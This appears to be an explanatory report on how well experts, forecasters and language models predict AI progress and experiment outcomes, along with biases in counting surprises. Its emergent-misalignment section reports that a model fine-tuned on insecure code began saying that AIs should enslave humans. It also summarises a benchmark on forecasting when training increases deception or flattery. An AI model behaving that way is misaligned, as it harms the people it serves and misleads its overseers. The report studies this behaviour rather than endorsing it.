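| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
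| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because these would suggest that their models could be used for attacks. Others thought the test was hard and didn't extrapolate its scores. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure for revenue, which was actually about $6.4 billion. Many also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the true figure would have produced only $19.2 billion.

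The respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and it did. They had doubted that models could give much help to people with only basic training.

Forecasters who expected very powerful AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think the scores are weak evidence of when machines will replace workers, so accurate benchmark forecasts aren't enough to determine whose longer-term forecasts to trust.

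### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers nearly identical questions. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* went to people who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778 respondents. Respondents in 2022 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, according to VentureBeat, the date was 2047. This 13-year shift suggests that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had surprised many researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who ran the surveys, caution that AI researchers have no known special skill at forecasting.

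Forecasts about mathematics did not move earlier in the same way. The 2023 respondents thought AI would take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

### The expert panel and its resolved questions

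The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy and colleagues described, has regularly surveyed academic, industry and policy experts since mid-2025. It also includes about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. Most of its questions are about 2030 or later, but AI has already passed several of the median forecasts.

Murphy and colleagues reported that in 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. According to Todd, AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

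AI exceeded expert forecasts even sooner on difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey that ended on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so a 33% score required five correct answers. Earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, although no single model had solved more than one.

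In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software tasks a model can complete with 80% success, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

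Forecasters were wrong about revenue as well as benchmarks. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it was already $100 billion in July. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The medians were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

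On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, and that the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts. The Riemann proof followed in November, after about six weeks of work by Alpöge and Claude. A year after the survey, AI had twice done something that the median expert had given a one-in-five chance of happening even once by 2030.

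The official scores will differ because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits two years before recognising a proof. The 10% forecast for 2027 will almost certainly get a good Brier score of 0.01. If the institute recognises either proof by 2030, that outcome will carry 2.3 bits of surprise under the 20% forecast. Todd, a member of the panel, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He calls that forecast badly wrong, although it would score well under the panel's rules.

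The experts gave both the prize rules and doubts about AI as reasons in their written comments, so it is hard to tell how many of the low forecasts came from each. Some noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Others thought the remaining problems needed deep new concepts that language models couldn't produce, or an entirely different kind of system. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025, 15 months before the Navier-Stokes solution, that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems.

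The AI Impacts survey gives a cleaner measure, because its answers don't depend on when the institute awards a prize. Suppose a researcher in December 2024 gave a 50% chance by 2054 and thought the chance was the same every year. The probability of success within two years would then be

1 − 0.5^(2/30) ≈ 4.5%

That is 4.5 bits of surprise. Most researchers probably expected the yearly chance to rise as AI improved, which would make the early result even more surprising.

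A median date can also hide a substantial probability of earlier dates. The small Metaculus question with a median of December 2035 still had a 26.5% probability of a date before 2030.

Some people did expect it this soon. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Twenty months later, OpenAI produced a solution to what was reportedly the same problem. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who gave only 2% for 2027, gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. He said Hassabis's statement influenced his 2030 forecast more than anything else. Many forecasters who gave low probabilities ignored such statements or dismissed them as company publicity. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the heads of AI companies promise within six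 months has tended to take six to 18 months.

The Riemann hypothesis is a particularly good test because people had named it for decades as a warning sign of very capable AI. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that after earlier results one could still ask whether the famous problems AI had solved just happened to suit it. That objection is much weaker for a problem singled out beforehand.

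### The revisions of 2026

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. Many readers thought this timeline was far too fast. In the group's own review, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measured progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

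The group's forecasts then moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only slight changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At that point Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would arrive before 2029.

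On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected such an AI in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main reason for this forecast, which cannot be scored yet, was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The estimate covers only Anthropic, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

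Well-calibrated forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, because they could make that revision immediately. All three of the group's revisions in 2026 were towards earlier dates, but three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance.

The expert panel has changed its forecasts much less. In spring 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. Between mid-2025 and that survey, the experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose by only 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. Some experts think benchmark results are weak evidence of AI's wider effects, a view that will take years to test. They had no need to change their forecasts of those effects much, even after AI exceeded their benchmark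 forecasts.

### Trends and judgement

It isn't clear that forecasters have improved. The forecasts for 2023 and 2025 were much better than those for 2022, but they came from different people answering different questions. In August 2025 Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, although the AI Digest's respondents had already predicted 40% for the end of 2025. The panel's errors in late 2025 and 2026 were again mostly underestimates. Todd thinks his forecasts improved after he noticed two specific mistakes. This is the best sort of evidence for learning, though he is judging himself.

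Simple extrapolation has been hard to beat. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts but did not clearly beat the trend rule. The institute notes that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such rules.

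On AI questions, it is often hard to choose which trend to continue. Todd's early forecasts were about halfway between the older rate of progress and the faster rate that began in 2024, and the faster rate continued. The choice of trend makes a large difference on the METR question. In early April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that the time horizon was doubling every four months, revising his earlier estimate of 5.5 months. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, those rates give about 6.4 and 4.3 hours by the end of the year. The panel's median of 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is slower than either of Kokotajlo's estimates.

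Todd's second mistake was to treat equal percentage-point gains as equal progress, even though benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve. Going from 2% to 4% doubles the odds of a right answer, and going from 10% to 20% slightly more than doubles them. By this measure, the Hypermind forecast for MATH, from 6.9% to 12.7%, meant that the odds would roughly double in less than a year. Minerva multiplied them by about 14, more than any trend available in 2021 would have predicted.

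Benchmark scores are still easier to forecast than new findings. A benchmark has past scores and a fixed scoring rule, and many companies are trying to raise the score. Many different improvements could raise it, so a forecaster can predict the score without knowing which ones will work. Steinhardt listed several possible sources of progress on MATH and didn't need all of them to succeed. A question about a particular proof, or about why a training method works, has no past scores to extend, and the answer may depend on a single idea. New methods can also break a benchmark trend, as Minerva did, but later scores soon establish a new trend that forecasters can use.

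These tournaments included questions about MATH scores and olympiad medals because those goals were already famous. None included a question about whether a network would start to generalise long after memorising its data, or whether random rewards would raise a model's test score.

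## Tests in which experts and models predict particular experiments

Outside the tournaments, a few research teams have described particular experiments to experts or language models and asked them to predict the results. Most of these tests date from 2025 and 2026, and few include human predictors.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave forecasters a research goal and two ideas for reaching it, such as two ways of bypassing a chatbot's safety training, and asked them to pick the idea that had performed better on more benchmarks. Both ideas in a pair came from the same conference paper, which made their scores comparable. Students checked the 1,585 test pairs against the original papers over four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

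For 45 of the pairs, the team recruited 25 specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics. They had written 19 papers each on average, and they spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority of the panel was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. With so few pairs, the uncertainty is large:

standard error = √(0.489 × 0.511 / 45) ≈ 0.075

The 95% interval runs from about 34% to 64%. Panels with no skill could easily have produced this result, but so could panels that are right 60% of the time.

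Counting only the best specialist on each topic raises the figure to 60%, but the team picked those specialists by their scores on the same 45 pairs. If five people tossed coins over nine pairs, the highest score would average about 69%, so the 60% is no evidence of skill. The specialists also agreed with each other only slightly more than coin tossers would, siding with their panel's majority 75% of the time rather than 69%. The team found that mathematically complex ideas often misled the specialists.

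The team's forecaster was GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and given summaries of related papers. It was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%) and on 77% of the full test set. Its seven-pair lead over the specialists is uncertain. By McNemar's test, the lead is statistically significant only if the model and the specialists disagreed on 11 pairs or fewer. With these scores, they would disagree on about 23 if their answers were unrelated.

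The paper's introduction calls the 45 pairs challenging, although the team describes sampling them by topic, not difficulty. The pairs were probably harder than average for the model, because a forecaster with 77% accuracy would have only about a 4% chance of scoring 64.4% or less on 45 typical pairs.

Without fine-tuning, leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, scored around 50%. The team asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that answered at random each time would have scored 25%, so the 50% may reflect a little skill rather than guessing.

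Other tests of this kind give similar figures. *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas* reports 77.1% accuracy for small models fine-tuned on past results and 61.1% for GPT-5. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), the more accurate of two general models picked the better-performing program in 61.5% of 18,438 pairs of machine-learning programs. A rule that always chose the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time.

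A forecaster who is right 77% of the time, and knows it, has an expected surprisal of 0.78 bits per question, compared with 1 bit for someone guessing. By Knuteson's measure, running the experiment would therefore be worth about 78% as much to that forecaster as to someone guessing.

Neuroscientists did somewhat better than the AI specialists at a related task in their own field. In BrainBench, a test by Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues, they had to tell a study's real summary from a copy with altered results. They chose correctly about 63% of the time, while language models did so about 81% of the time. Jiaxin Wen's team considers that task easier, since even a small fine-tuned model scores above 80%. An altered result may also fit badly with the rest of the summary, which gives the forecaster a clue that no one has when predicting an experiment that hasn't been run.

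Published papers leave out many ideas that failed, so Jiaxin Wen's team also tested its forecaster on 33 pairs, each pairing an unpublished idea for prompting language models with an existing method. The forecaster picked the better method in 21 pairs (63.6%). The 95% interval, from 47% to 80%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

### Ratings before and after the work

The unpublished ideas came from a project led by Chenglei Si at Stanford University. In its first stage, specialists read research proposals without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them, and rated the model's ideas more novel. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang then recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas assigned at random. Each spent over 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other specialists reviewed without knowing where the idea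 came from.

Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. The model's earlier advantage disappeared, and the human ideas now scored higher on many measures. The first reviewers had rated how well each idea was likely to work, so part of the drop reflects mistaken predictions, although they gave ratings rather than probabilities. Ideas were assigned at random, so it is unlikely that the model's ideas dropped more because they went to weaker researchers.

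### Emergent misalignment

The clearest case of a team measuring how surprising a discovery was before publishing it comes from AI safety. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and receives code with an undisclosed security hole. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, when asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans. The team called this emergent misalignment.

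In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans describes how the team narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and training on insecure code that the user had requested for a good reason mostly did not either. Training on number sequences containing 666 and 911 did produce it, at least when the test questions were formatted like the training data. The model still refused most harmful requests, so the training had not simply removed its safeguards.

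Before releasing the paper, the team showed researchers who did not know the results a long list of possible outcomes that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to Evans, these researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he calls the exercise "a little survey" and says he knows of no theory that had predicted the effect.

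After publication, some readers called the result obvious, but the people in the survey had judged it without knowing which outcomes were real. The survey recorded degrees of surprise, not probabilities. Its ratings may also exaggerate how surprising the general finding was, because a detail as specific as praise for Hitler will sound unlikely even to someone who expects the training to do some broader harm.

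The team was not looking for the effect. In *finding emergent misalignment*, Betley explains that he had trained the model for another project, on whether models can describe their own habits. OpenAI's filter had at first rejected the training file. He asked the model how aligned it was with human values, though he no longer knows why, and its low rating surprised him. A colleague then suggested checking whether the model was actually misaligned. The final wording of the question about humans and AIs gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, and with 2,000 training examples the effect is very weak. The researchers in the survey could judge the outcome only because the team had already found it by accident.

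At the end of his talk, Evans listed predicting such behaviour as an open problem. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned it into a test in *Alignment Forecasting*. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given training set will significantly increase a bad habit, such as flattery or deception. The team reserved the five strongest of its 17 models and some of the training sets for 426 test questions. The habit increased in about 22% of them.

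Leading models did little better than chance when the team simply asked them for predictions. The best, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, ranked a case in which the habit increased above one in which it did not 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. Models predicting the effect of training on themselves did worse than chance. By then, more than a year after Betley's paper, it was known that narrow training can cause broad misalignment, but these models still could not reliably predict where the effect would appear.

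A forecaster built for the task raised the 65% to 80%. It uses a language model to search the training set for signs of harm, and a simple formula to combine the language model's ratings with how often the habit appeared in earlier experiments and how prone the model was to it before training. The forecaster's Brier score was 0.134, better than the 0.172 from always answering 22%. Chen and colleagues measured the habits with multiple-choice questions, which may not match how the models behave in open conversation.

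### How much a change will help

Researchers choosing which experiments to run often need to know how large an effect will be. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three language models propose 288 changes to programs for eight small data-science contests. Five models then predicted the new score from the program, the idea and the code that implemented it. The team could use 269 of the ideas. It measured every score change in standard deviations of the actual changes on the same task.

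The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49, meaning its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. The weakest, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13. If the results follow a bell curve, picking Opus's top-ranked idea would achieve about 70% (√0.49) of the best idea's improvement over the average idea. Accuracy varied widely by task; Opus had an R² of 0.94 on detecting abusive comments but 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

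Opus also predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of the ideas. Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of the ideas to improve the score, and for the other half to look reasonable but make it worse. The changes went the intended way about 74% of the time, so a forecaster who only recognised the intention would be right about that often. Sometimes both the proposer and the forecaster were wrong. For example, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold stronger penalty on large parameters as a harmful change to the dog-breed program, and Opus predicted a fall of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

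The paper reports that every model underestimated large changes. When the team fitted a line to the predicted changes against the actual ones, the slope for Opus was 0.61, so an actual improvement of 2 corresponded to a prediction of about 1.2. But this happens to any forecaster with incomplete information, because a sensible prediction lies somewhere between the possible outcomes. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster,

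slope of predicted against actual changes = R²

By that standard, the slope for Opus should have been 0.49, not 0.61. Regressing the results on the predictions gives a slope of 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80, so when Opus predicted an improvement of 1, the average result was about 0.8. Its predictions were slightly too extreme, and the other four models' were more so. Someone using these predictions should reduce the predicted gains a little, but expect the biggest successes to exceed their forecasts.

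*TasteVal* tests how well people and models choose experiments, which depends partly on predicting results. Its eight unpublished tasks cover work such as selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models. A person or a model proposes experiments, and a separate AI model codes and runs them within a budget of 40 hours on one GPU. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task. Opus 5.5 matched the best of them, who used 2.3 times as much computing power (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

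For the prediction test, models saw 1,173 experiments from these attempts and forecast each one's score, knowing the scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt. *TasteVal* measures

scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between earlier scores

and caps it at 2. Predicting that the score will stay where it was gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. Repeating some experiments with new random seeds showed that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211. Models have closed half of the gap between the first guess and this floor, which puts their error at about 0.41. Measured from the better guess, they have closed a little over two-fifths of it. On the current trend, they would close 90% of the original gap by about October 2030.

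A model can choose experiments more efficiently than a good human researcher even if it predicts their results only moderately well. It can correct its mistakes after each result, while someone relying on predictions alone cannot. The experiments were also fairly conventional. A review of 540 final submissions by models found that they combined or modified known methods, and that none had a wholly new component.

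Training on past results can make predictions much more accurate on familiar problems. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on nearly 500,000 programs and their output. It predicted a new program's score to within 5% in 78% of cases. But the new programs were for the same 17 tasks as the training programs, and copying the score of the most similar training program was that accurate in 56% of cases.

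### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Researchers also make predictions while an experiment is running, when they decide whether to stop it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs, showed forecasters the first 20% of each along with its settings and code, and asked for the rest of the curve. The score is

skill = 1 − (forecast error / error from repeating the last value)

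averaged across runs, so repeating the last value scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1.

On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, and LC-PFN, a curve-fitting program that gets no description of the experiment, scored 0.62. Most of the information was in the shape of the curve. Prior knowledge helped more on the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, where the best scores were 0.43 for a language model and 0.13 for a curve-fitting program. On runs by hobbyists and others who had recorded few measurements, even the best language model scored only 0.31.

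No method reliably predicted which training runs would fail. Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 runs that eventually failed with 200 similar healthy ones. When the failure was 2% of the planned training away, the best models rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one 73% of the time. When it was 10% away, they did so 61% to 67% of the time. When the team allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, all but one of the monitors caught at most 41% of the failures. The exception relied on a measurement the team had used to define many of the failures.

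The team trained 72 small language models in 36 pairs. In one model of each pair, a code change took effect after step 150 and froze the part of the network that represents words. The forecasters saw only a description of the change and the training before it took effect. Two language models correctly picked the better run in all 36 pairs, and one of them predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, close to the actual 0.116. Because every pair tested the same change, with different random seeds, step sizes and schedules, a forecaster needed only one correct judgement, that freezing part of the network would hurt, to get all 36 right.

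Forecasts like these can still reduce the amount of training needed. In ten groups of pretraining runs, continuing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first gave a final loss close to the best in the group. This used 34% to 43% less training than continuing as many of the runs leading at that point as were needed to do equally well. In fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the model's choices were no better than continuing the leading runs.

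### How close the tests come to frontier research

The tests differ so much in what they ask that their scores can't be ranked against each other:

| Test | What forecasters predicted | People tested | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* | The better of two ideas | 25 specialists | Mostly from published papers |
| Chen and colleagues | Whether training increases a bad habit | None | Fine-tuning on small datasets |
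| Bansal and colleagues | The score after a change | None | Runs of at most 15 minutes |
| *TasteVal* | The score of the next experiment | None for this part | One chip, 40 hours per attempt |
| Zhao and colleagues | The rest of a training run | None in the main comparison | Public runs and 72 small models |

The lack of human forecasters matters most for the tests of late 2026. These tests measure what current models can predict, but not whether an experienced researcher would have done better or worse on the same questions. The 24 experts in *TasteVal* could have answered those questions too, but they only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The one panel of AI specialists judged 45 pairs, spending a few minutes on each. Researchers choosing their own experiments can think for days, ask colleagues and run a small pilot first, so the panels' 48.9% may understate what researchers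 can do.

The mix of questions also affects the scores. Two ideas from the same paper are often both plausible, which makes choosing between them hard. Many of the changes in Bansal's test are routine adjustments, some of which an experienced engineer would find easy to judge. Chance also limits accuracy, because Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once. Even a perfect forecaster would have missed some of the results, and nobody knows how many.

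Seeing similar past experiments makes predictions much more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs, its error in predicting loss curves fell by 39%, and the improvement was larger when the nearest run was more similar. Someone trying to predict the first case of grokking or emergent misalignment would have had no closely similar experiment to consult.

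Frontier developers also work at a much larger scale. None of these tests involved predicting the result of a full pretraining run at a leading company, where a wrong choice costs the most. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss, which shows that some results at that scale are predictable. But the forecast relied on a series of smaller runs of the same kind, which may not exist for a new training method.

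## Why famous surprises do not give a frequency

Grokking, double descent, AlphaGo and emergent misalignment all surprised many experts, but a list of such cases cannot show how often deep learning experiments have surprising results. Calculating that frequency would require counting every experiment that researchers ran, including those that were routine or never published.

Suppose researchers run 10,000 experiments and 2% of the results are surprising. They publish half of the surprising results and a fifth of the others. Years later, people in the field remember 10% of the published surprises and 0.5% of the other papers:

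| Experiments | Surprising | Other | Share that is surprising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 200 | 9,800 | 2.0% |
| Published | 100 | 1,960 | 4.9% |
| Remembered | 10 | 9.8 | 51% |

Someone who judged from memory would overestimate the rate about 25-fold, although every remembered result is real. In terms of odds, the calculation is

remembered odds = true odds × publication ratio × memory ratio

The publication ratio is how many times as likely researchers are to publish a surprising result as an ordinary one (2.5 here). The memory ratio is the same comparison for remembering a paper (20 here). Their product is 50. Nobody seems to have measured this product for deep learning, and without it nobody can calculate the rate of surprises from famous cases. If half of the remembered results were surprises, a product of 10 would imply a true rate of 9%, and a product of 200 would imply 0.5%.

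The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described the memory filter around 1980 in *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can recall it, so dwelling on failures makes them seem more frequent than they were. People rarely talk about training runs whose loss fell as planned. Even published results can go largely unremembered, as when physicists published the double descent peak decades before it became famous.

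The rate of surprises also depends on what counts as one experiment. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models and found that laboratories had been making their language models too large. That could count as one surprise in more than 400 training runs or one surprise in one study. The most useful unit for anyone considering replacing experiments with predictions is a question that somebody would otherwise run an experiment to answer.

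People also have to decide beforehand what would count as a surprise. Fischhoff cites the statistician Persi Diaconis on tests of a supposed psychic, B.D., who never specified in advance which result would be remarkable. Some coincidence or other is far more likely than any particular one. A training run produces a great many measurements, and if a researcher looks at 50 independent ones, each with a 1% chance of an odd value, the chance of finding at least one oddity is

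1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

### Hindsight bias

Other distortions, such as hindsight bias, make surprises look rarer than they are. In a 1977 study by Fischhoff and Paul Slovic, described in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), all participants read how several experiments worked. One group then learned the results, while the other considered the same results as possibilities. The group that knew the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to recur if someone repeated the experiment. Asking them to explain how the opposite could have happened weakened the bias but did not remove it.

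FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, part of a catalogue of replications, reports that another team repeated the first of these experiments in 2021 with 608 people and again found the bias. The average effect on judgements about the future was 0.40 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then about 61% of the time a person who knows a result will rate it more likely to recur than a person who doesn't, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

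Other attempts have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful and two failed replications of Fischhoff's original 1975 hindsight experiment. Munnich and colleagues found little hindsight bias in two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students, that used four published studies on topics such as television and language delay in children. Students who received the result with an explanation rated it slightly more surprising, on average, than those who had not been told it was the real result. But all participants had to explain an alternative result before giving a rating, and the researchers suspect that this removed the bias.

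Even a modest hindsight bias can change a count of surprises that uses a cut-off. Suppose a result counts as surprising if experts gave it less than a 10% chance. If they later remember giving each result twice the probability they did, every result they gave between 5% and 10% drops out of the count. But a bias of this size probably doesn't cancel the tendency to remember surprises more than expected results. If people came to regard three of the ten remembered surprises in the example as expected, surprises would still make up 35% of the results they remember, against a true rate of 2%.

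Fischhoff thought hindsight bias was hard to notice because people immediately fit a new result into what they already know. Warning them about it has little effect. He recommended arguing that events could have gone otherwise and looking for records made before the outcome. For Pearl Harbor, these include transcripts of the information that reached the command there before 7 a.m. on the day of the attack. One biographer of the Civil War general Robert E. Lee tried not to learn about later events while writing about each period. For a training run, the equivalent records are the planned length, the budget and the messages in which people discussed whether the run was worth doing. The essay *Hindsight bias* sets a stricter standard, accepting only predictions written down in advance.

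### Failures that stay unpublished

It is also a surprise when a method that nearly everyone expected to work fails, but researchers have little incentive to publish such failures. In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues complain that machine learning typically rewards only positive results. Researchers leave out the negative ones, and other groups unknowingly repeat the same failures.

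This filter can make surprises rarer among published papers than among experiments. Suppose that 600 of the 9,800 experiments counted as unsurprising in the example had actually failed after researchers confidently expected them to work, and that researchers publish only 5% of such failures. The true rate of surprise is then 8%, but surprises make up only 6.6% of papers.

Companies hide results of both kinds. OpenAI kept its loss figures private for years, and DeepSeek gave no scores for the methods that had failed. The total number of experiments is even harder to determine when each one costs almost nothing. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that researchers may then keep changing the set-up until something works, and their final paper won't show how many versions they tried. Access to the training logs would not necessarily help. *Computer Science Conferences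 Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that researchers decide what to log and which runs to share, and can edit the logs before sharing them.

The best estimate of this filter's size comes from psychology, where some journals publish registered reports. Reviewers assess the plan for a study, and the journal decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis in the paper found support in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. If the two groups differed only in which results reached print, a positive result would have to be

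(0.96 / 0.04) / (0.44 / 0.56) ≈ 31

times as likely to appear in an ordinary paper as a negative one.

The real ratio could well be smaller. Scheel and colleagues think the gap may arise because registered reports have less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both. A researcher who tries several analyses until one is significant turns a negative result into a positive one instead of hiding it. Psychologists may also choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses. Still, *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning* (2019) cites an earlier study with similar results, in which 61% of 127 registered reports in biomedicine and psychology published negative results.

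None of these percentages is a rate of surprise, because a hypothesis doesn't come with a probability. But they show how badly the filter could mislead someone checking researchers' forecasts. Suppose psychologists had given each of their hypotheses a 70% chance. They would look much too optimistic judged by the registered reports, where 44% held up, but too cautious judged by the ordinary papers, where 96% did.

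### Preregistration in machine learning

Workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have tried something similar on a small scale. They accepted papers that described experiments before the researchers ran them. A second review then checked only that the researchers had made a good-faith attempt to carry out the plan, according to the workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*.

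PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) contains 23 of the resulting papers but no count of how many hypotheses succeeded. The organisers prepared a summary of positive and negative results for a talk the next year, NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021), but its abstract gives no figures. The 2021 workshop accepted ten proposals but made submitting the results optional, so a team could still drop a project that had gone badly. These workshops give some idea of how seriously a few researchers took the filter, but not of how large it is.

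They also did not change normal practice. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues still did not require preregistration.

A sample of preregistered experiments might not be typical either. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) raises the possibility that researchers would favour experiments with predictably positive results. Surprises would then be rarer among registered experiments than among the rest. A character in the paper's dialogue also discusses a researcher who ignores a negative result and then registers something he has already observed as if it were a prediction.

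A few recent projects have published their own failed predictions. In *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), all three first-stage tests missed the thresholds that the researchers had fixed beforehand. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the researchers wrote down what a null or unwelcome result would mean before each paid experiment, and two of the verdicts were unwelcome.

*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models keep during pretraining, has a more complete record. Of its 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed, and 8 could not be scored because a measurement or intervention did not work. Of the 34 scored predictions, 35% failed.

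Whether 12 failures is a lot depends on how confident the researchers were. If they gave each prediction a 65% chance of passing, they should have expected 12 failures, but only three or four if they gave each one 90%. The record lists passes and failures without probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the team judged its own uncertainty well or was badly overconfident.

### Whose surprise people quote

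Histories of deep learning tend to quote people who were memorably wrong, such as Piet Hut on Go or Yann LeCun on what a "GPT-5000" could never learn. In a large enough field, someone will have dismissed almost any result in advance. The LEAP experts disagreed so widely about whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 that a writer can make AI's success look expected or astonishing by choosing whom to quote.

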